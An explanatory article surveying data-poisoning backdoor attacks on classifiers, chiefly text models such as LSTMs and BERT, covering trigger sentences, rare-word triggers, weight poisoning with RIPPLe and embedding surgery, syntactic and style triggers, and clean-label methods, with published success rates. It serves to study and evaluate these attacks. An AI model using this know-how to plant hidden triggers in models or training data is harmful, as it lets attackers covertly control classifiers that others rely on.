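# Data poisoning backdoors in text classification, and how the same attack works on graphs, malware detectors and biometric systems

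## How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

In a data poisoning backdoor attack, an attacker adds a few prepared examples to the training data of a machine-learning classifier, or alters a few that are already there. The trained model then contains a hidden rule, called the backdoor. Whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input, the model assigns that input to a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. On inputs without the trigger, the model works about as well as it would have without the attack, so its owner has little reason to look for a fault.

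The trigger can be a few bright pixels in an image, a sentence in a film review, a small cluster of connected points in a network, a pair of glasses or a sound.

Poisoning is older than backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted hidden rules in classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs (*BadNets*).

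### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for instance, sorts e-mail into "spam" and "legitimate". In supervised learning, the builder of a classifier starts with a training set of examples, each pairing an input with a label, the correct class. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, summed over all the training examples. The builder then checks the model on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

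The training loss includes a term for every example, regardless of who supplied it. The model can lower this loss using features that a person would not use. If a phrase occurs only in messages labeled "legitimate", it helps the model predict that label during training, even if it looks irrelevant to a reader.

### The attack in three steps

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) describe an early attack on a type of neural network that reads text in sequence. They divide the procedure into three phases, which fit attacks on other data just as well.

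First the attacker makes the poisoned examples. Suppose he wants his spam to pass a filter. He picks a harmless phrase as the trigger and "legitimate" as the target class. He then inserts the phrase into 100 spam messages and labels them "legitimate".

The victim then trains a model on a data set that contains these 100 messages. Apart from the phrase, they resemble thousands of other messages in the set that are labeled "spam". To lower its loss on the poisoned messages, the model has to use a feature that distinguishes them from the other spam, and the phrase is the one they all share. Training therefore tends to give the phrase a large weight towards "legitimate". This weight does not affect ordinary mail, which does not contain the phrase.

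In the last phase, after the victim has put the filter to work, the attacker writes new spam and inserts the phrase. A network could in principle memorise the 100 poisoned messages, in which case the phrase would not work in a new message. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), whose attacks target face recognition, attributes the success of one of them on new inputs to ordinary generalisation: the poisoned examples and the later triggered inputs come from the same distribution, so a model that fits the first will usually fit the second.

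The attacker's goal has a compact formal statement. Let F be the model that the clean training set would have produced, F′ the model that the poisoned set produces, v the trigger and t the target class. Dai and Chen ask for two equations:

F′(x) = F(x) for an ordinary input x

F′(x + v) = t for the same input with the trigger

The plus sign means insertion, such as pasting a sentence into a review or covering part of a photograph. If the first equation holds, the attack stays hidden because testing on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish F′ from F. Real attacks satisfy both equations only approximately, so experimenters need to measure how close they come.

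### How researchers measure success

If an attacker alters 100 messages in a training set of 10,000, the poison count is 100 and the poisoning rate is 1%. The denominator varies slightly between papers. Dai and Chen add poisoned examples to the clean set but divide by its original size, so adding 1,000 to 10,000 clean examples gives a rate of 10%, although the poisoned examples make up only 9.1% of the enlarged set. The difference is negligible at low rates.

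Suppose a clean model and the poisoned model are tested on 2,000 untouched messages, half of them spam. The clean model classifies 1,900 correctly and the poisoned model 1,890. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched messages a model classifies correctly. It is 95% for the clean model and 94.5% for the poisoned one, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

To measure the attack success rate, the experimenter inserts the trigger into the 1,000 spam messages and counts how many the poisoned model classifies as legitimate. If the count is 920, the rate is 92%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives a formula that, like this calculation, leaves out the legitimate messages. They already belong to the target class, so even a model with no backdoor would classify most of them as legitimate. If the experimenter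 included all 1,000 and the model classified 980 of them as legitimate, the reported rate would rise to 95% without the attack being any better. A clean filter also makes mistakes, so if it lets 50 of the 1,000 spam messages through, a success rate of 5% is no evidence of a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also check the backdoor's precision by measuring the success rate with a wrong key. This is how often the model still gives the target class when shown a pattern that resembles the trigger without matching it. The attacker wants this rate to be zero, because otherwise strangers could set off the backdoor by accident and the model's owner might discover it.

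### BadNets

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a large network and hires someone else, the attacker, to do it. The customer specifies the network's structure, supplies the training data and accepts the model only if it reaches a certain accuracy on examples the customer has kept back.

The customer specifies the network's architecture, so the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and override the classifier. The attack therefore depends on whether a single standard network can learn both tasks from poisoned data.

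Experimenters planted a backdoor in a small network that classified handwritten digits, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The clean network classified 99.5% of test images correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The experimenters added triggered copies with false labels to the training set and trained the network again. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images. In a more complex attack, the network was trained to label each triggered digit as the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of images. Some filters in the first layer of the backdoored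 networks responded specifically to the trigger.

The road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, which was meant to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Model in the experiment by Gu and colleagues | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
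|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages barely change, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the models would pass a validation test. But with the bomb sticker, accuracy on the speed-limit class dropped by 12 points, which a customer who checked each class separately might well notice. The experimenters also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign shows that a physical trigger can work, but gives little evidence of how reliably.

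The digit attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data, though that is a large share by later standards. In some digit runs, however, the experimenters had to change training settings, such as the step size, before training on the poisoned data would converge. Only an attacker who controls the training, such as a hired trainer, can make those changes. *BadNets* alone therefore left open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor just by contributing data to a victim who trains the model himself. Later the same year, Chen and colleagues showed that this was possible in face recognition.

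### Neighbouring attacks

The older form of poisoning aims to do general damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from normal correspondence, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Security researchers call this an availability attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. It is easy to notice because the model's usual accuracy figures collapse. Targeted poisoning is subtler and changes the model's answer only on a few inputs the attacker chose beforehand. It needs no trigger, but that leaves the attacker without a pattern he can add to new inputs at will.

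To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes a normally trained model err. He doesn't interfere with training, so he depends on whatever weaknesses the model already has. Other researchers had already designed stickers that made such a model misread stop signs. Gu and colleagues note that those stickers needed particular patterns, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose an inconspicuous pattern and use training to make the model respond to it. But the backdoor attacker must alter both the training data and the input he wants misclassified. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

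Finally, an attacker with access to the model can skip the data and edit the weights, or alter the training program. The last experiment in *BadNets* combines poisoned data with weight editing. A user downloads the backdoored classifier for American traffic signs and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived: accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% with the trigger, while the trigger lowered a clean network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which reduced accuracy to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it. This stronger effect required access to the model, so it isn't evidence of what poisoned data alone can do.

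### What the attacker controls

Even for attacks that work only through data, researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker can do, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows those assumptions.

The main distinction between these attacks is whether the poisoned examples have false labels. In a dirty-label attack, such as the spam example above, the poisoned examples come from other classes and are falsely labelled as the target class. In a clean-label attack, they belong to the target class and are labelled correctly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) observed that most backdoor work up to then relied on false labels and so assumed access to the labelling process. Outsiders often lack that access. In malware detection, Vassilev and colleagues note, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures or other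 external methods decide its label. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, though most backdoor attacks in their survey alter both inputs and labels.

False labels can also expose the attack, because a person reading through the data may notice an abusive message marked as harmless. Correct labels avoid this risk but make the attack harder. A poisoned example from the target class already has the features of that class, so the model can classify it correctly from those features and the trigger adds almost nothing. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found the standard attack ineffective when it was restricted to images from the target class. The paper proposed altering the images slightly first to make their normal features harder to use, so that the model would rely more on the trigger.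 According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally needed a higher poisoning rate and reached a lower success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still treats attacks with false labels and attacks with correct labels as the two main families.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. These terms don't always separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data. Dai and Chen assume an attacker who has no information about the model but holds a small part of the training set. Chen and colleagues assume one who has no information about the model and none of the training set. Kirci and Gursoy assume an attacker who can read all the training data but has never seen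 the victim's model. This attacker trains a surrogate model to stand in for it and uses the surrogate to decide which examples to poison.

*Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack on images that poisoned 0.05% of the training set, compared with 10% in *BadNets*. The attacker worked under tighter restrictions and knew only representative examples of the target class, but had to compute the poisoned images, whereas *BadNets* pasted in a pattern. The work involved also depends on the size of the training set. One per cent of 10,000 messages is 100, which a person could write in an afternoon, but one per cent of ten million is 100,000. A large training set therefore offers some protection against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, but none against one that needs a fixed number of examples.

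## Experiments on text classifiers with inserted words and sentences

In *BadNets*, the trigger for the digit classifier sat in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image, but a film review has no equivalent blank area. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) explain in *BadNL* that an attacker can slightly shift many pixel values in an image without anyone noticing, whereas text consists of separate symbols, and 0.5 can't be added to the word "movie". The attacker has to insert, delete or replace something, usually where a reader can see it. Even a tiny edit can change the meaning. For example, one extra letter turns "not" into "knot", which may make a negative sentence positive.

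The trigger's position also matters more in text than in images. The networks usually used to classify images recognise a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, but networks for text are sensitive to word order, so a trigger may work at the end of a review and fail in the middle.

A text classifier first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers known as the word's embedding. The network that Dai and Chen attacked in 2019 was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads these vectors one after another and keeps a running memory c. At word number t it updates the memory as follows:

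c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

The term g(t) is new content computed from the current word and the network's previous output. The factors f(t) and i(t) lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory the network keeps and how much new content it adds. Training adjusts the weights that produce all three. If the trigger changes the memory a lot and f(t) stays close to 1 afterwards, the change lasts until the end of the review, when the network computes its answer. A trigger can therefore, in principle, work from anywhere in the text.

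### Dai and Chen's film reviews

Dai and Chen took 20,000 reviews of fewer than 500 words from the film website IMDB, half of them positive, and split them equally into a training set and a test set. Their LSTM read each review in both directions. Trained on clean data, it classified 84.50% of the test reviews correctly.

They then picked between 50 and 500 negative reviews, inserted a trigger sentence into each, changed the label to "positive" and added the results to the training set. The shortest trigger, "I watched this 3D movie", has 5 words and expresses no opinion of the film. A 10-word version added "with my friends last Friday", and a 15-word version also mentioned "the best cinema nearby". The trigger could be inserted between any two words, so that the model would learn to respond to it anywhere. In one poisoned review, it interrupts a comparison between Jet Li and Jackie Chan.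 An attacker using the finished backdoor can instead place the trigger where it reads naturally.

| Poisoned reviews (poisoning rate) | Success, 5-word trigger | Success, 10-word trigger | Success, 15-word trigger | Clean accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.52% | 72.59% | 78.44% | 83.60–83.99% |
| 100 (1%) | 81.96% | 90.29% | 95.47% | 84.01–84.37% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.76% | 98.15% | 98.32% | 84.04–84.25% |
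| 300 (3%) | 99.27% | 99.07% | 99.73% | 83.72–84.17% |
| 400 (4%) | 99.53% | 99.53% | 99.73% | 83.49–84.43% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.60% | 99.73% | 99.40% | 84.09–84.29% |

With 100 poisoned reviews, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean reviews stays within half a percentage point of the clean model's. The success rate given in the abstract, around 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, holds only for the longest trigger. The five-word trigger sentence fails on nearly one review in five. Doubling the number of poisoned reviews to 200 removes most of the difference between the two triggers.

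Dai and Chen conclude that longer triggers work better at low poisoning rates. But they tested only one sentence of each length, and each longer sentence contains all the words of the shorter one plus new ones. The new words may matter more than the length, and Dai and Chen left the influence of a trigger's content to later work.

Each success rate is measured on 300 triggered reviews and averaged over five training runs. For a true rate near 90%, a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, and retraining the model does not reduce the error from the choice of reviews. The 13.5-point gap between the shortest and longest triggers at 1% is too large to be chance, but the dip from 99.53% to 98.60% for the shortest trigger could be.

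The table also lacks a success rate for the clean model. That model misclassifies 15.5% of ordinary reviews, so if its errors fall evenly on both classes, it would label about 46 of 300 negative reviews positive without any backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later proposed subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's. With this rough estimate of the clean rate, the lowest figure in the table would fall from 57.52% to about 42 percentage points, while the highest would still exceed 80. Dai and Chen also did not test phrases that resemble the trigger, such as "I watched this movie" in an honest review.

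These results come from one network and one set of film reviews. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), by the same two researchers, extended the test to four data sets: IMDB, DBpedia, 20Newsgroups and Reuters. They used six trigger sentences on each, producing 24 backdoored models, and showed that the attack also works on text other than film reviews. But they set the poisoning rate for each model so that the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, which means the success rates alone cannot show which data sets are easier to attack.

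### Rare words in pre-trained models

By 2020, many builders of text classifiers started with a downloaded model instead of training a network from scratch. They took a model such as BERT, which Google had trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further on their own labelled examples. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the downloaded model, given that the victim's fine-tuning on clean data might erase it.

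"Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models" uses five triggers that rarely occur in ordinary English: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". A common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite what the model had learned about it. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is missing from the victim's data, so a rare trigger's embedding stays close to the one the attacker set.

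Kurita and colleagues added two techniques to make the backdoor last. Write θ for the model's weights, L_P for the loss on triggered texts with the attacker's label, and L_FT for the loss that the victim will minimise. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of L_FT, and to a first approximation this changes the attacker's loss by

−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the attacker's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The first technique, RIPPLe, therefore trains the model to minimise

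L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term penalises weights at which the victim's first fine-tuning step would damage the backdoor, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An attacker who lacks the victim's data computes L_FT on a similar data set.

The second technique, embedding surgery, comes before this training. The attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate the target class and replaces each trigger word's embedding with the average of theirs. In a film-review classifier, the embedding of "cf" would start out close to those of words like "great" and "amazing".

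The tests covered film review sentiment, abusive language and spam. In the results below, the attacker knew the victim's training data and the victim used standard settings.

| Share of triggered texts that the model assigned to the target class | Clean model | Poisoned training alone | With RIPPLe | With RIPPLe and embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
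| Abusive messages | 7.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |

The spam row is the exception. Poisoned training alone let nearly all the spam through, but it also lowered the filter's F1 score on ordinary mail from 99.0 to 41.0. This score reflects both missed spam and legitimate mail marked as spam. RIPPLe with embedding surgery kept the score at 98.8 but let only a little more than half the spam through. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a few inserted words cannot outweigh the clear signs of spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

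The added techniques mattered most when the attacker had to guess the victim's data. With one substitute set of film reviews, poisoned training alone flipped 14.5% of negative reviews, while RIPPLe flipped 99.8%. With two other substitutes, all the methods reached 100%. Kurita and colleagues also raised the victim's fine-tuning step size from 0.00002 to 0.00005, which cut the full attack's success on film reviews from 100% to 65% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

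The attack also worked with names that appear in ordinary writing. After the same treatment, the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, caused the model to classify every negative film review in the test as positive, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 92%. A company could in principle use such a model to make what people write about it look favourable.

This is model tampering more than data poisoning. The attacker chooses the loss function, edits embeddings, runs the first stage of training and puts the trigger into half of his own training examples. The victim's data contain no poisoned examples. Even the column for poisoned training alone describes a model that the attacker trained and handed over. The results show that BERT can learn a rule about a rare word and keep it through later training, but not how many examples an outsider would need to slip into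 someone else's data. A backdoor planted that way would not have to survive a later round of clean fine-tuning, because the victim's own fine-tuning would plant it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues argued in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) that releasing a poisoned data set and releasing a poisoned model are different scenarios and that researchers should evaluate them separately.

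### Edits to characters, words and sentences

In *BadNL*, the attacker poisons the training set but does not run the training. The victim either trains an LSTM on the poisoned data or fine-tunes BERT on it. Chen, Salem and colleagues tested triggers of three sizes, from a changed character to a changed sentence.

Whether a misspelling can serve as a trigger depends on how the classifier splits text. A classifier with a fixed dictionary replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" symbol, and that symbol becomes the trigger. An honest reviewer's typing error could therefore activate the backdoor. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, so a particular misspelling or plural can remain recognisable.

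On IMDB, with an LSTM and a poisoning rate of 10%, changing one character succeeded on 100% of reviews when the altered word was at the end, 89.5% when it was at the beginning and 71.8% when it was in the middle. Changing three characters succeeded on at least 99.6% of reviews in all three positions. Characters that the software reads but the screen does not display also worked, with success rates of at least 99.3% at the end of the text on all three data sets.

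Chen, Salem and colleagues tested how far an attacker can adapt a trigger word to its surroundings. They had a language model suggest a word that fitted each review, then looked for a word whose embedding lay between those of the suggested word and a fixed, hidden trigger word. When they used a word halfway between the two and placed it at the beginning, the attack on IMDB succeeded on 96.5% of reviews. When they used the suggested word itself, success fell to 50.3%. The poisoned reviews then had too little in common for the model to learn a reliable rule, so an attacker who varies the visible word has to keep something in it the same.

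*Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models* (Sun, 2020) made a similar comparison with BERT on short film-review sentences. The edits included changing "hero" to "her", replacing "innocence" with "purity" and putting "Wow!" in front of the sentence. Character edits succeeded on 92.13% of the test sentences, while word and sentence edits succeeded on 100%. Accuracy fell from 92.85% to about 92% in each case. Sun gives no poisoning rate, so the experiment shows that all three kinds of edit can work but not how much poisoned data each needs.

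Sun called his triggers "natural" because the text remains readable English after they are inserted. A grammar checker found almost all of the rare-word triggers that Kurita and colleagues used, and Sun expected it to have trouble with his. He reported no test with human readers, who could still notice the false labels.

### Word frequency and position

How many poisoned examples a single-word trigger needs depends heavily on the word. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews with triggers of different frequencies and looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave 90% success. This minimum rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews that contained the word anyway. They estimated a lower bound on it, with both quantities in per cent:

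minimum poisoning rate ≥ 0.15 + 0.092 × share of reviews containing the word

In the training set of 42,500 reviews, the bound for a word that hardly ever occurs is about 65 poisoned reviews. It is 282 for "director", which appears in between 5% and 6% of reviews, and 3,679 for "the", or almost 9% of the set. The bound is higher for common words because every correctly labeled negative review that contains the word is evidence against the rule the attacker wants the model to learn, and the attacker needs more poisoned examples to outweigh it.

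With 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the trigger word "director" worked on 99.56% of test reviews when it was always in the same position, but on only 22.85% when its position was random. The attacker could restore the success rate by poisoning about 1% of the reviews instead. A fixed position requires fewer poisoned reviews but is easy to notice, because anyone who counted where each word occurs would find "director" in that position about 20 times as often as in others.

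These results seem to conflict with those of Kurita and colleagues, who inserted their trigger at random positions in five runs and got a 100% success rate every time. But they used nonsense words in sentences that averaged 11 words, and half of their training examples contained triggers. *BadNL* likewise found that position made no difference for invisible characters in short sentences classified by BERT. Position seems to matter when the trigger is an ordinary word, the texts are long and few training examples contain it. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed would face these same conditions.

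Li and colleagues judged that the attacker's best choice is to insert medium-frequency words at random positions. Rare words work with fewer poisoned examples, but many text-processing systems replace them with the "unknown" symbol before the classifier sees them. Rare words also stand out in a simple count, because nearly every text that contains one has the same label.

### Rare words as the standard comparison

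Inserting rare words became the baseline against which researchers compared new attacks. It almost always works and is easy to reproduce, since it requires only a short list of words and no extra software, and Kurita and colleagues published their code. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) shows the resulting convention. It uses "BadNet", originally the name of an attack on images, to mean inserting one, three or five of Kurita's words into a text. It uses "InsertSent" to mean Dai and Chen's attack with a shorter sentence, either "I watched this movie" for texts about films or "no cross, no crown" for other texts.

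Results reported against "BadNet" can involve different attacks in different papers. Kurita and colleagues used the name for a poisoned model that the victim later fine-tunes on clean data, whereas the later experiments put the rare words directly into the victim's training set. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), "BadNet" still means rare words, but an automatic procedure picks them in place of the original five.

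Poisoning rates have also risen. *BadApex* (2025) uses a rate of 20% on all its data sets and reports 100% success with the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Dai and Chen had reached 96.76% with a nearly identical sentence at a rate of 2%, though on a different network and different data. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) uses rates from 5% to 30%. Papers also calculate the rate differently. *Kallima* (2022) gives it as a share of the target class, so its 10% means 5% of a training set with two equal classes and 2.5% of one with four.

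At these poisoning rates, existing attacks succeed at or near 100% of the time, so a new attack cannot beat their success rate. Researchers proposing one have to argue instead that its trigger is harder to notice, and almost any trigger is less noticeable than a stray "cf". This is the usual argument for triggers based on grammar or style, although Shen and colleagues found that much of these triggers' success did not come from the backdoor. Testing on triggers like "cf" also makes defences look better, because such triggers are the easiest to find. A keyword filter's success at removing "cf" and "mb" is little evidence that it would catch a word like "director".

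An attack's success rate also doesn't show how many triggers were inserted, which can vary with the length of the text. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into sentences averaging 11 words and 30 into e-mail chains averaging 328, so triggers made up about 9% of the text in both cases. An image attacker usually needs only one patch. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) notes that text attackers may have to repeat the trigger several times, and proposes a measure that weighs the trigger's length against the length of the text.

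An attacker may need far less poisoned data than the large amounts that are convenient in experiments. *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion* (2023) describes a method that searches for the most effective trigger word and the most useful examples to poison. With false labels, ten poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. Those ten examples made up 0.145% of a set of film-review sentences and 0.008% of a much larger set of news articles. With correct labels, the same method needed 1.5% of the training data.

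## Experiments on text classifiers with hidden triggers and correct labels

A reader can easily spot a stray "cf" in a film review, and so can a program. A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. Researchers sum up its estimates for a text of N words as the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

Predictable text has low perplexity. A nonsense word is very improbable and raises the perplexity, so a defender can look for words whose removal lowers it. A trigger sentence reads more smoothly, but it appears word for word in every poisoned example. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, raise a similar objection to an attack in which a language model wrote a new sentence around the trigger word each time, since every sentence still contained that word.

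### A sentence structure as the trigger

Qi and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of words. A parser splits a sentence into nested parts, and the top two layers form its syntactic template. "I like apples." has the template S(NP)(VP)(.), which means a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. Their trigger was the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.). *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains that SBAR is a subordinate clause, such as one beginning with "when". A paraphrasing network called SCPN rewrote texts to fit the template, turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

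SCPN works with twenty common templates. The attackers chose the one that was rarest in the victim's training data, so few correctly labelled examples contradicted the hidden rule. They discarded paraphrases with repeated words or very high perplexity and gave the rest the target label.

The tests used data sets of film-review sentences (SST-2), offensive language (OLID) and news topics (AG's News), with an LSTM and BERT as victims. Success rates were above 90% and sometimes reached 100%. But Qi and colleagues had tuned the poisoning rate to make success as high as possible while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The resulting rate was 20%, or 30% when the victim fine-tuned BERT again on clean data. On AG's News, 20% is about 21,600 articles.

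The paraphrases can also lose the meaning of the original. In an example from *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), the syntactic trigger turns the complaint "No movement, no yuks, not much of anything" into "When he got no movement, he had no idea." A model that calls the second sentence positive hasn't clearly made a mistake. This may help explain the finding by Shen and colleagues that much of such triggers' success did not come from the backdoor. Honest reviewers also begin sentences with "when", so they could set off the backdoor by accident.

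The template is still in use. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* combines it with the subjunctive mood. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses it as a test attack and rewrites and relabels 10% of the texts outside the target class.

### A writing style as the trigger

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a writing style as the trigger, such as that of the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics. Their rewriting tool, STRAP, first paraphrases a text into a neutral style. A second model, trained to turn neutral paraphrases back into one particular style, then rewrites the result. To choose among five styles, the researchers trained the victim model to tell original texts from rewritten ones and picked the style it classified most accurately.

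They also changed the training. The victim minimised

L = L_t + L_a

where L_t is the usual classification loss and L_a is the loss of a second small classifier attached to the same network, which has to tell whether each training text is poisoned. This makes the network pay attention to style, but only someone who runs the training can add L_a. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, slightly less often than attacks with inserted words. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) describes another attack of this kind.

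*Mind the Style of Text!* also reports an experiment that makes these success rates harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues rewrote test sentences to fool models that had no backdoor. With up to 50 attempts per sentence, style rewriting caused a clean BERT to misclassify 91.5% of SST-2 sentences, and rewriting with SCPN did so for 52.8%. A backdoor attacker normally rewrites a sentence once and in a fixed style, so these figures overstate what rewriting alone would contribute, but they show that it can change a model's answer without any trigger. Human annotators checked 200 of the successful rewrites from each method and found that only 49.5% of the style rewrites and 43% of SCPN's kept the original sentiment. For the rest, the model's changed answer may have been correct.

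### A different trigger for each text

NURA, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, can use a different trigger for each text. The language model GPT-2 generates a sentence to follow the input, and that sentence is the trigger. For example, GPT-2 adds "No one is going to stop." to the complaint about "no yuks".

The attackers train the sentence generator and the victim's classifier together, with three losses. The first trains the classifier to label clean texts correctly and to give triggered texts the attacker's chosen label. The second trains it to label a text correctly when the added sentence was written for a different text. The third keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2 so that its sentences stay fluent.

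NURA succeeded on 94.3% of triggered texts from AG's News, 93.8% from SST-2 and 94.2% from OLID. On mismatched pairs from SST-2, the classifier gave the correct label 88.9% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues left out the training on mismatched pairs, that figure fell to 52.5%, while the success rate rose to 99.5%. Without that training, the classifier apparently learned to respond to generated sentences in general. Making each trigger specific to its text lowered the success rate by a few points.

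This procedure requires control of the victim's training, so an attacker who only contributes data could not follow it. In one variant, the attackers left the generator unchanged and still achieved success rates between 87% and 90%, but they also trained the classifier.

### Why correct labels weaken a trigger

The attacks above pair the trigger with false labels. *Backdoor attacks in text classification* (Eralp and Gürsoy, 2026) still lists clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, among the field's emerging issues.

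The standard training loss shows how much a correct label weakens the trigger. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the loss on that example is −log p. A training step raises the score for that label with a force proportional to

1 − p

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a spam message and labels it "legitimate", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.02. The error is 0.98, and training corrects the model in proportion to it, partly by changing the weight on the trigger. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to a message that really is legitimate, the model may already give that label a probability of 0.98 because of the message's ordinary words. The error is then 0.02, so the correction is 49 times smaller.

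Researchers have tried two methods for an attacker who can't change labels: giving the model more trigger words to learn from, and choosing texts for which p is low.

### BITE and its many trigger words

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, used many ordinary words as triggers and tied each of them a little more closely to the target class. They measured the tie with a z-score. Let p₀ be the target class's share of the training set, f the number of texts that contain a word, and p̂ the share of those texts that belong to the target class. Then

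z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / f )

If half of a training set is positive and a word appears in 100 of its texts, 50 of them positive, the word's z-score is 0. If an attacker inserts the word into 69 more positive texts, 119 of the 169 texts containing it are positive and its z-score rises to 5.3. Every label is still correct, and 69 texts are only 1% of SST-2's training set.

The attacker finds natural places for new words by hiding one position in a sentence at a time and using a language model to suggest words for it. He keeps suggestions that have a probability of at least 0.03 and leave the sentence close to its original meaning, and he limits the edits to about one for every three words. He then picks the word that can reach the highest z-score, inserts it wherever it fits in the texts he is poisoning, and repeats the process for the next word. In one example, the trigger words include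 "just", "really", "even" and "film", and "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film".

Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set, kept all labels correct and had no control over the training of the BERT model they attacked. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

| Trigger (1% poisoned, correct labels) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Hate speech | Tweets sorted by emotion |
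|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 17.0% | 55.3% | 20.8% |
| Sentence structure | 30.9% | 78.3% | 33.2% |
| BITE, without access to the full training set | 32.3% | 63.3% | 30.9% |
| BITE, with access to the full training set | 62.8% | 79.1% | 47.6% |

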